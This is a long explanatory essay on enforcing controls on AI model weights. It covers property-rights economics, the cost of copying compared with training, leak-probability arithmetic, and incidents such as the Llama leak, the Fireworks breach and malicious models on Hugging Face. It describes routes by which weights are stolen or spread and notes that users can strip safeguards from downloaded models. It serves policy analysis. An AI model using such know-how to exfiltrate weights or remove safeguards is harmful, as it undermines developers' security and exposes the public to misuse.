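# International enforcement of controls on model weights and other copyable digital assets

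## What model weights are and what it means to control them

A trained artificial intelligence model is stored as a computer file containing its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy and suitable software and chips can run the model. Controls on model weights are the laws, contracts and security measures that limit who may have a copy. Some protect a developer's investment, much as copyright protects a film studio's. Others are security controls, meant to keep abilities useful for cyberattacks or weapons-making away from people who would misuse them. In both cases the file is hard to contain, because copying it costs next to nothing, even though making it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a copy works as well in one country as in another. Music, encryption software and printable gun designs raised much the same difficulty earlier.

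### How training produces weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how much the first unit's output counts in the second unit's sum. When a user types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds the results at each layer, and turns the final numbers back into words.

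An algorithm sets the weights during training. They start out more or less random, so the model's output is noise. The algorithm repeatedly compares that output with real examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and then save the final weights.

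Training data and program code matter too, and developers often hold them back when they publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still singles out the weights as the component that matters for governance, because anyone who has them can adapt the model to new purposes without repeating the expensive part of the work.

To use a model, someone who has the weights file also needs a program that implements the network, enough chips to hold the weights in working memory, electricity, and somebody to keep the system running. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is an example from the top end of the range. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips for serving it to customers, according to *Kimi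 K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026), a guide by the computing vendor Yotta Labs. Smaller models need far less. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, makes the general point that a downloaded model replaces access fees with bills for computing, engineering and maintenance. Economists call such further requirements complementary inputs.

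### The price of a copy

A model with two trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up two terabytes and fits on one consumer hard drive. The file size varies with the number format. NVIDIA lists Kimi K3's weights in a four-bit format, which at half a byte per weight would make a file of 1.4 terabytes. Yotta Labs gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. The difference is presumably scaling factors and parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely.

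Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. Assuming round prices of two cents per gigabyte for a month of cloud storage and ten cents per gigabyte for sending data out of a data centre, storing two terabytes for a month costs $40 and transferring them costs $200.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is about two million times the price of the copy. If the assumed storage and transfer prices were ten times too low, training would still cost 200,000 times as much. The cost of the largest training runs has not fallen since. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that it would pass $1 billion by 2027, and Poleg's chart of Epoch's data up to July 2026, in *The price of the frontier*, shows the costliest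 run still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

Even so, the cost of the final training run understates what a copier saves, because the developer also pays for salaries, earlier experiments, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of this spending, respectively.

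Company-wide accounts overstate how much money someone would save by copying a model's weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, but that sum includes the cost of answering customers' queries, which a copier would also have to pay.

### Three terms from economics

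A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Light from a lighthouse is non-rival, and so is a recorded song. Model weights are also non-rival. If a second holder, meaning any person, firm or state with a usable copy, acquires the weights, the first holder may lose sales or a military advantage, but its model runs as before. Chips are rival, because an hour of a chip's time that goes to one user is unavailable to everyone else.

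Excludability describes how well someone can keep others from using a good and how much that costs. An orchard owner can build a wall, and a newspaper can put its website behind a subscriber login, but both measures cost money and can fail. Excludability therefore depends on circumstances as much as on the good itself. An article behind the login, for example, becomes hardly excludable once a subscriber pastes it into a public forum.

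The third term, externality, means a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing. If a household never updates its internet router, criminals may use the router to attack a stranger's website, and the stranger bears most of the damage.

Economists call a good that is non-rival and non-excludable a public good, and one that is non-rival but excludable a club good. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the term club good to weights that a developer discloses only to approved parties under contract. The same file can change from a club good to a public good in an afternoon without any change to the weights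 themselves.

### Open and closed weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the developer and its chosen hosts, and users send questions to the model over a network and receive only its answers. The term "open-weight" implies less access than "open-source". Özcan and colleagues point out that a user who has the weights but lacks the training data and full code cannot reproduce the model from scratch.

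The developer of a closed model can sell access through other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and their marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Selling access does not establish whose machines hold the weights, but if another company holds them, its security matters as much as the developer's.

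A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can reverse its decisions about the model after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, notes that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer loses each of these powers over any copy that somebody has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its refusals and pass it on, and the developer may never learn of it.

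### How a capability spreads

A capability can reach new hands by five routes, and only some of them involve the file.

| Route | What happens | Can a control on the file reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The developer publishes the weights | Yes, before publication |
| Licensed transfer | The developer gives approved parties a copy under contract | Yes, through the choice of recipients and the terms |
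| Theft or leak | An outsider takes the file, or an insider or licensee passes it on | Yes, through security beforehand; afterwards only by pursuing each copy |
| Distillation | A rival trains its own model on the outputs of the first | No, since the original file stays where it is |
| Independent training | A rival builds a comparable model with its own data and chips | No, since the rival makes a new file |

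*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts how Meta went through the first three within five months. Early in 2023, Meta offered the weights of its Llama language model to people who applied for access. On 3 March someone leaked them to the public, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. On 18 July it released the successor, Llama 2, for open download. Meta could pursue unauthorised copies in spring and give away a better model in summer without any legal contradiction, because the decision was Meta's to make. The sequence does not show that the leak forced the release, since Meta may have had commercial reasons for it.

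An owner can keep legal rights over model weights after publishing them, even when it no longer has any practical way to stop others from using them. Meta's licence for its later models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Chinese users used the models for military purposes anyway.

The last two rows of the table show a limit to what even perfect custody can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer that never loses a file can still keep a cyber capability out of general circulation for only about half a year. It is less clear whether latecomers spend less to reach the same point. Denain and Wu expected that companies behind the frontier could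 skip much of the experimentation and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation but Z.ai's do not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Even an effective control on the original developer's file does not restrict a rival's file, but a law can still do so if it binds the rival.

### On whose behalf

Proprietary control restricts access to model weights for the owner's benefit, usually so that the developer can charge for access and recover its costs. The owner may waive it. Non-proliferation control restricts access to protect third parties whom the model might harm, and it binds the owner too.

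Proprietary and non-proliferation controls overlap heavily in practice. A thief who copies the weights, for example, breaches both. They differ when a developer that built its model lawfully and owns every right in it wants to publish the weights. Proprietary control permits this because an owner is free to give its property away, but the developer would breach any non-proliferation control that covers the model.

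The reason for binding an owner in this way is that the decision to release weights affects outsiders, which economists call an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model, and the victims of an attack would have no contract with the developer and no say in its decision to publish. Open release also benefits outsiders. The *MAIAM* proposal opposes it at the frontier but grants that open weights allow independent auditing, reproducible research and less dependence on a handful of providers. A developer acting in its own interest may therefore publish weights it should have withheld, or withhold weights whose release would have done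 far more good than harm. The externality is a reason to doubt the owner's judgement, but it does not establish whether a regulator should restrict release or encourage it.

Governments can restrict the sharing of model weights in several ways. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, considers a ban on wide distribution, licences for firms that receive weights, staged release, and export controls, which require a state's permission to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. All of these can stop an owner who is willing to share. Unlike proprietary control, they need someone other than the owner to enforce them, because a company that wants to publish its weights lacks the motive to guard them that a company selling access has.

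It is harder to say who must enforce a control on weights, and over how wide a territory, for it to hold. It could be the developer, its home state, the few states able to train such models, or every state with the chips to run them. NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and talent into more permissive jurisdictions, and that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries able to develop such models did not restrict them too. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed-weight models, opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. It holds that these tests would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. Both positions concern the states that can produce a dangerous model, but far more states could store or run a copy. A rule that binds every producer may still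 fail if one copy reaches a place where nobody enforces it.

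## Property rights as exclusion that someone must pay for

Since the 1960s, some economists have explained property rights by comparing the cost of excluding others with the benefit. They developed the theory by studying land and animals. It only partly fits computer files, because use wears out a pasture but not a file.

### Beaver, barbed wire and gold

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) argued that property rights develop when the gain from internalizing an externality becomes larger than the cost of doing so. Internalizing a harm or benefit means making the person who causes it take it into account when deciding what to do.

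His main case is the fur trade around Quebec, which he took from the research of the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock. She found no sign of private hunting land in the account of a Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with the Montagnais, now usually called the Innu. Every animal one hunter took was lost to the others, but people hunted for food and a few furs, so the loss was too small to be worth policing. Then European traders made furs valuable, and hunting increased. A hunter who spared animals so they could breed was now leaving them for someone else to sell.

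By the early eighteenth century, families near Quebec were hunting on separate territories. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking their boundaries by putting their crests on trees. Some families divided their land into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and left a reserve in the middle. A starving man could kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail, so the owner kept the part that traders paid for.

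Demsetz contrasts these forests with the south-western plains, where no comparable rights emerged. Exclusion would have been less worthwhile there because the plains had no animal of similar commercial value before cattle arrived, and grazing herds wander so far that a hunter would have struggled to keep them on his own land. Demsetz admits that a rigorous test of his thesis would need much more evidence than this one group of examples.

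The cost of exclusion fell in the American West. Anderson and Hill (1975), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, treated establishing and protecting rights as an activity in which people invest according to its costs and returns. Cattle owners at first paid for exclusion in wages. Anderson said in an interview for Reason's *Soundbite* that their associations posted cowboys in camps along the boundaries between grazing districts to hold the herds in and deter rustlers. Barbed wire later did much of this work more cheaply. Hornbeck found that after its arrival, farmers in the counties with the least wood for fencing settled more land and shifted towards crops that stray cattle could ruin. Productivity rose for those crops but not for hay, which suggests that the gain came from keeping animals out.

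In both cases, someone could exclude others before anyone had formal title. This order is central to Umbeck's theory in *The California Gold Rush* (1977), which holds that a person must be able to exclude rivals before there is any right to sell or enforce. California tested the theory after gold was discovered there in January 1848. Within weeks, the military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. The army could hardly intervene, since soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted for the goldfields. Miners agreed among themselves who could dig where. In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), Umbeck went further, arguing that such agreements rest on force because a miner will not accept a smaller claim than he could take and hold by fighting.

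Scholars dispute how well the miners' agreements worked. *Order Without Law?*, a later study of the same mining districts, found that their codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim holders, and that insecurity and litigation were chronic. The codes may have regulated competition for claims more than they secured ownership.

The miners had what Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, calls an economic right, which is a person's ability, in expected terms, to enjoy a good or exchange it. They lacked a legal right, which is what the state assigns. *Economic Property Rights* develops the distinction and adds that legal rights usually strengthen economic ones but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. A thief can use stolen goods without any title, and an owner whose goods are easy to steal has a weak economic right even with good title.

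Some scholars object to calling the thief's position a right. Hodgson argues that control of a resource is mere possession and that property requires legal sanction, while Cole and Grossman, in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, warn that economists' own definitions of the term could mislead policy. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction matters for weights because a developer can have a sound legal claim to a file that thousands of strangers are running, and a thief can have full use of a file without any claim to it. It is clearer to call the developer's position a legal right and the thief's position control.

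### The rule as an inequality

The theory comes down to a comparison. Exclusion pays when

B > C,

where B is the gain from keeping others out and C is the cost of defining the right and enforcing it. Definition means settling who may do what, for example by surveying a boundary or writing a contract. Enforcement means detecting and stopping those who do it anyway.

Suppose each cow on a pasture produces milk worth $120 a year minus $1 for every cow grazing there, because the animals compete for grass. Keeping a cow costs $20 a year. If anyone may use the pasture, herders add cows until each one earns only what it costs. This happens at 100 cows, when each produces $20 of milk and the land earns nothing. A single owner would keep 50 cows, each producing $70 of milk, and make a profit of $2,500, which is B.

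If fencing and patrols cost $3,000 a year, the pasture stays open. It becomes worth enclosing if cheap wire, as in Anderson and Hill's case, cuts the cost to $1,000, or if the price of milk doubles, much as the price of fur rose in Demsetz's case. At the doubled milk price, the owner would keep 55 cows and clear $6,050.

Umbeck saw a difficulty with the second route. Richer land attracts more trespassers, and people fight harder over how to divide it, so C rises along with B. He accused Demsetz of ignoring the cost of forming rights. That is a little harsh, since the comparison with the plains turns on cost, but Demsetz did not consider that the cost might climb with the prize. In Umbeck's diagram, cost consists of a fixed sum F plus a share k of the property's value V. Rights then pay only if

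V > F / (1 − k),

and only if k is below 1. With F at $1,000 and k at one half, the property must be worth more than $2,000. If every extra dollar of value brought a dollar or more of extra enforcement cost, no price would ever be high enough. Umbeck simply assumed that cost rises more slowly than value. That is plausible for a goldfield. For a file that intelligence services want to steal, somebody would have to show it.

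### A file does not wear out

Suppose that, instead of a pasture, the resource is a model that costs $500 million to train, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A million people could use it, and their yearly benefits, after paying for computing, are spread evenly between $0 and $4,000 per person. The model is assumed to be obsolete after a year to keep the arithmetic short.

If the developer cannot keep anyone out, other companies host copies and competition drives the price down to the cost of computing. All million people use the model and gain $2 billion between them. Unlike in the example of the hundred hungry cows, no user gets less because another has joined. But the developer earns nothing towards its $500 million, and if it foresees this, it will not train the model.

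If the developer spends another $100 million on security and legal work to exclude people who don't pay, it can charge $2,000. Half a million people pay, which brings in $1 billion and leaves a profit of $400 million. The other half million go without, although they would have gained $1,000 each on average and their use would have taken nothing from anyone. Economists call this lost $500 million a deadweight loss.

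The inequality therefore has different results before and after training. Before training, exclusion makes the model worth building. Afterwards, if the only concern is how much people benefit from the existing file, exclusion wastes $500 million of benefits and $100 million of effort. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes this dilemma. Existing information should be free apart from the cost of passing it on, but free information gives nobody a reason to pay for research. To the extent that an inventor excludes others, people use the invention too little.

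Demsetz accepted the incentive argument for copyright and patents and thought that the same variables governed ideas and land. *Property or Monopoly?* (1990) describes the incentive argument as the standard case for patents: without exclusive rights, competitors could copy an innovation without paying for the research. But ideas resemble land less than Demsetz allowed, because a fence protects grass already in the pasture, while excluding people from an existing file protects only the prospect that someone will make another.

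The argument also establishes less than owners sometimes claim. Developers need some way to recover their costs, but it need not be control of the file. Arrow himself favoured having government or other bodies that do not depend on profit pay for much research. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 after paying to train it, so at least one developer expected some other return. The argument justifies only as much exclusion as is needed to secure the investment. In the example, a developer that earned $700 million would still have trained the model.

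### Rivalry in value

Stern (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*, disputes the premise that one person's use of information leaves others no worse off. He grants that two people can sing the same song at once. But he argues that property exists to settle conflicts over resources, and that people can have such conflicts even when use doesn't deplete the resource, because one person may want to use it while another wants it left alone. His opening example is the musicians who demanded that Donald Trump stop playing their songs at rallies, even though the rallies left the recordings intact. Stern concludes that using information can leave others worse off, and that their loss may exceed the user's gain.

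Secrets create another kind of conflict. If a trading formula earns one fund $10 million, two funds that have it may make $3 million each, because each moves the price before the other can buy. Copying the formula doesn't change it, but the first fund loses the advantage of being the only one to have it.

When a second company hosts a copy of a model's weights, the first loses sales, but most of that loss is a gain to customers, who pay less. Demsetz noted that property rights commonly let people harm a competitor by making a better product. Lost revenue is a reason for exclusion only to the extent that it discourages future investment, which is the incentive argument again.

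When copying ends a security advantage, unlike a commercial one, customers don't get lower prices to make up for the loss. Suppose a model can find flaws in widely used software, and the companies that maintain the software have it first. They can repair the flaws before attackers learn of them, but they lose this head start once a criminal group has a copy. The same applies to a state that loses a military lead, although its rival would count the loss as a gain.

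Stern's objection shows that spreading weights is not always harmless, but it does not restore the argument from the pasture. The hundredth cow does the same damage whoever owns it, while the harm from another copy of a flaw-finding model depends on who holds it. Another hospital's security team adds protection, and an extortion gang adds risk. This kind of rivalry is a reason to keep out particular holders, but it gives the developer no special claim to choose which ones, and the gang's likely victims are the people who most want it kept out.

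### What an owner of weights can claim

Copyright, trade secrecy and contract law might each legally support a developer's control over model weights, though none was written with weights in mind. The American rulings below show the main difficulties, but other countries may resolve them differently.

Copyright is the least certain. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused protection to the listings in a telephone directory, because copyright requires a minimum of creativity, however much labour or expense a work took. Spending half a billion dollars on computing therefore does not in itself create a copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author, and an algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data, the design and the training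 method, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light. But a court might regard the weights as a working part of a machine, and American copyright does not cover systems or methods of operation. No court appears to have decided whether copyright covers weights, and Meta's attempt to take down the leaked copies of Llama did not lead to a judgment on the question. British law is more generous on authorship, since its 1988 statute credits a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, but whether weights qualify is also untested.

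Courts have ruled on whether model weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so reproduced them. Neither court decided who, if anyone, owns a copyright in the weights.

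Trade secrecy fits closed weights much better. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it. The statute does not require a human author. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. The case did not concern weights, but a well-guarded weights file would probably meet the same test.

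Trade secrecy is a weak protection because it depends on the control it is meant to support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property but held that an owner loses the right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up trade secret protection for them. A developer whose weights are stolen can sue the thief and anyone who knew or should have known of the theft, but little secrecy remains to protect once the file is common knowledge. Trade secret law also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering.

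Contracts can fill some of these gaps, because parties may agree to restrictions that copyright would not impose. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another American appeals court enforced the licence on a telephone database while assuming that copyright did not protect the listings. The court noted, however, that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy in the street. A company that receives weights under contract must keep to the terms, but those terms do not bind a stranger who downloads the file from that company's careless employee.

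### Why an owner's rights do not bind the owner

A non-proliferation control has to stop a lawful owner who wants to publish. Copyright and trade secret law cannot do this, because the owner is free to authorise copies or disclose the secret. Contract binds a developer only if the developer has promised someone not to publish, and the parties can normally cancel that promise. None of the three lets a possible victim of misuse sue simply because publication is dangerous.

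People threatened by a model could in principle pay its developer to hold back. Demsetz thought that owners and their neighbours could settle many externalities by such bargains, but that the bargains fail when the person being paid has no right to exclude others. For example, a farmer asks an engineer to stop building a dam on common land. The engineer offers to stop for a price, but he cannot promise that another engineer will not take over the job. The people threatened by a model would likewise have to pay every developer able to train a comparable one, and first they would have to find each other and agree on who pays.

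A developer that sells access guards its weights for its own sake, which also protects outsiders to some extent. But it won't buy extra security that costs more than the developer itself would gain. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a 95% chance of keeping its weights secure for the year, and another $200 million would raise that to 99%. The developer would gain an average of 4% of its $1 billion in revenue, or $40 million, so it declines. If a leak would do $10 billion of harm to other people, the same spending would spare them $400 million on average. B exceeds C once their losses are included, but the developer's property rights don't require it to include them.

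A state that wants those losses counted has to impose its own duty. The United States has done this for inventions since 1951 through the Invention Secrecy Act. The government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security, even when the applicant developed it privately and wants to publish. The applicant can claim compensation. A foreign laboratory that independently makes the same invention can still publish it.

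## What changes when a copy costs almost nothing

If 100 organizations hold a model's weights file, someone who copies it from one of them has the whole model, however well the other 99 guard theirs. A thief who robs one of a company's 100 warehouses gets only the stock stored there, and the company can count what is missing and sometimes get it back. A developer may never notice that someone has copied its file, and recovering one copy does nothing about the rest.

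### One leak is enough

Suppose n holders each have a copy of the weights, and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, meaning that a leak at one holder makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. Each holder then keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is

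1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 holders and about 63% with 100. To bring the chance back down to 1% with 100 holders, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.01%. The same arithmetic applies inside a company, with employees who can copy the file in place of holders.

If each of 100 warehouses has a 1% chance of being robbed in a year, the chance that thieves rob at least one is also 63%. But each robbery takes at most a hundredth of the stock, so the average loss is at most 1% a year, no more than if the company kept everything in one building with the same risk. Chips are like the warehouse stock, because each theft or smuggling run yields only the chips taken. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled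 Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Anyone who wants another 5,000 has to smuggle those too, whereas a weights file only has to be smuggled once because it can then be copied.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model suggests that it can be much too low. The weights leaked a week after Meta began offering them to researchers. If 100 recipients had each had a 1% yearly risk of leaking them, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been about 2%. If one of the recipients was the source, then Meta was unlucky, there were many more than 100 recipients, or they were much less careful.

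Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak the file. If 99 holders each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and one has a risk of 20%, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 28%. Perfect security at the 99 would reduce it to 20%, whereas taking the file away from the riskiest holder would reduce it to about 9%.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because holders share suppliers. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. In the second, criminals reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, in Network Security Magazine, reports that the damage spread to customers, including the coding company Cursor. An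 attacker stole a key that Cursor had given Fireworks, used it to copy Cursor's data, found more passwords there and then reached Cursor's internal tools. The magazine also links data thefts at Uber and Notion to the Fireworks breach.

Leading developers also share suppliers. In *AI #192*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that testers hired or invited to find weaknesses got into Anthropic's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, through flaws in other companies' products. OpenAI relies on Slack too. Access to a messaging account doesn't give an intruder the weights, but the account may hold passwords and plans that help the intruder get closer to them.

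Dependence can make the formula too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Suppose 100 holders could leak a model only through one cloud host that they all use, and the host has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of a leak is then 1%, the same as each holder's own risk, because all the failures happen together. More often, a shared supplier adds another way for the model to leak. If ten holders each have a separate risk of 1% and their common supplier has a risk of 2%, the combined risk is about 11%. The greater danger from a common host is that it may store weights for many developers, so that one intrusion releases many different models.

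An intelligence service that wants a particular model creates another kind of dependence, because it can try one holder after another until it succeeds. The formula therefore indicates the direction of the risk more reliably than its size. Adding a holder makes a leak less likely only if the new holder replaces a less secure one or helps the others protect their copies.

### Copies that nobody can recall

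Meta offered Llama to researchers on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account written soon afterwards. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so a court or company has no central server to shut down.

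Users soon put copies of the weights on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Meta sent takedown requests. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

American copyright law gives hosting companies a reason to cooperate with such requests, since they can avoid liability for what users upload if they remove it promptly after a proper notice. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a repository, or project folder, called llama-dl, which contained a script for downloading Llama. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and every copy users had made on the site, 403 in all. It did not have to wait for a court to confirm that Meta had a copyright in Llama. Removing the script from GitHub did not affect the weights on people's own computers or the BitTorrent download.

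Nobody knows how many copies of Llama exist. A hosting site can count downloads, but it cannot track how many of those files people later delete or share. A developer trying to recover every copy therefore cannot tell whether it has succeeded.

Two incidents in 2024 show how little an owner can do about a copied model, even when it knows what happened. In January, an anonymous user posted a large language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a leak but not retrieve the file. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal and suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. In April, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later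 because they had missed a required safety test. Other users had already saved the weights and soon reposted them.

Hosting companies can remove material in bulk once somebody identifies it. GitHub took down about 31,000 projects in 2024 after roughly 2,000 valid copyright notices, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. The targets included copied code, pirate apps and emulators that run Nintendo games on other machines. These figures don't show how much of the deleted material survived elsewhere.

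The best count of reposted model files comes from the news outlet 404 Media. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. Many such models are small add-ons to a larger image generator, so people can save and repost thousands of them with little effort. A model that fills a whole hard drive is harder to repost, but a few determined people are enough to keep it available.

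A platform also has to find the files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five models that could infect the computers of people who ran them. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November 2026, when all five were still online. One of the two uploaders also had a mirror on another service, Ollama. Deleting the models from Hugging Face would protect future visitors but would not remove the mirror or the copies already downloaded.

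Removal still helps where harm depends on the number of casual users. Someone who wants to make a fake sexual image of a classmate may give up if the model takes an hour to find, but a criminal group that needs one copy of a model for breaking into computers will keep looking. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, conclude that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes "very challenging". Most of the plans they examine for stopping dangerous AI work therefore depend on securing weights and limiting open release beforehand.

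### Thefts that leave nothing missing

The owner of stolen model weights may not notice the theft, because the file stays on the owner's machines and the model keeps working. Theft of computing is much easier to notice. Chip time used by a thief is unavailable to anyone else, so someone is billed for it. The criminals who broke into Fireworks wanted access to hosted AI models, which they could resell while the victims paid the bills. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen such schemes run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Copying a file adds only the cost of the transfer to anyone's bill, and that may be small enough to overlook.

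The Fireworks case shows how slowly facts about weights can emerge. Fireworks said in its first notice, on 9 October, that it had found no sign of leaked account or model data, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* on the Chinese news site DoNews. On 9 November it added that the intruders had accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) connects the "incomplete models" with the early-October intrusion, which would mean the company took a month to disclose their exposure. If the intruders reached the models only during the second intrusion, on 24 October, the first notice was correct. It is also unclear whether the intruders took a usable copy or wanted one.

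Hugging Face, a target because it stores so many models, disclosed an intrusion within days in July 2026. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company knew by then that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, but was still checking whether partners or customers had lost data. Investigators have to reconstruct copying from access and transfer records, which an intruder may have altered or avoided leaving.

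Large files are slightly easier to protect because a security team can watch for transfers as large as two terabytes. A thief who sends such a file at a hundredth of the speed of a one-gigabit-per-second connection is much harder to detect, but the transfer takes about 18 days, which gives the team more time to notice it. A four-gigabyte model takes under an hour at the same speed.

If a security team catches a thief partway through copying a file, it can cut the connection and may prevent most of the file from being stolen. Once the thief has a complete copy, quick detection helps only until the thief passes it on.

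As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced the theft of a flagship model's weights. Their security may have worked, or a thief or victim may have kept quiet. The public knows about the Llama and Miqu leaks because someone posted the weights online, but a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The number of known leaks is therefore a minimum and a poor basis for estimating p.

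### What a copy still needs

Whether someone who has a model's weights can use them depends heavily on the model's size. The smallest version of Llama had 7 billion parameters. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who got the leaked file running in about 22 gigabytes of video memory, roughly what the best gaming cards of the time offered. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks a model of that size to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Gomes notes that standalone programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run such compressed models at home, where no cloud company can see what they do.

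Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, more than 400 times as large. Some current AI chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them should hold the model, though it could serve far fewer users than the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends. The server draws more than ten kilowatts, too much for a household socket. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, renting it costs $40 an hour, or about $6,700 a week. Renting 64 chips for a year costs $2.8 million. A laptop owner cannot run Kimi K3, but criminals with a modest budget could afford to use it occasionally. The price of computing limits how much a holder can use such a model more than whether they can use it at all.

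Which inputs hold a misuser back depends on the harm.

| Input | Scarce for | Not scarce for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once | Fake images, scam messages, a few hundred technical questions |
| Skill | Keeping a large cluster running, or completing an attack that the model cannot finish alone | Installing a small model and removing its refusals |
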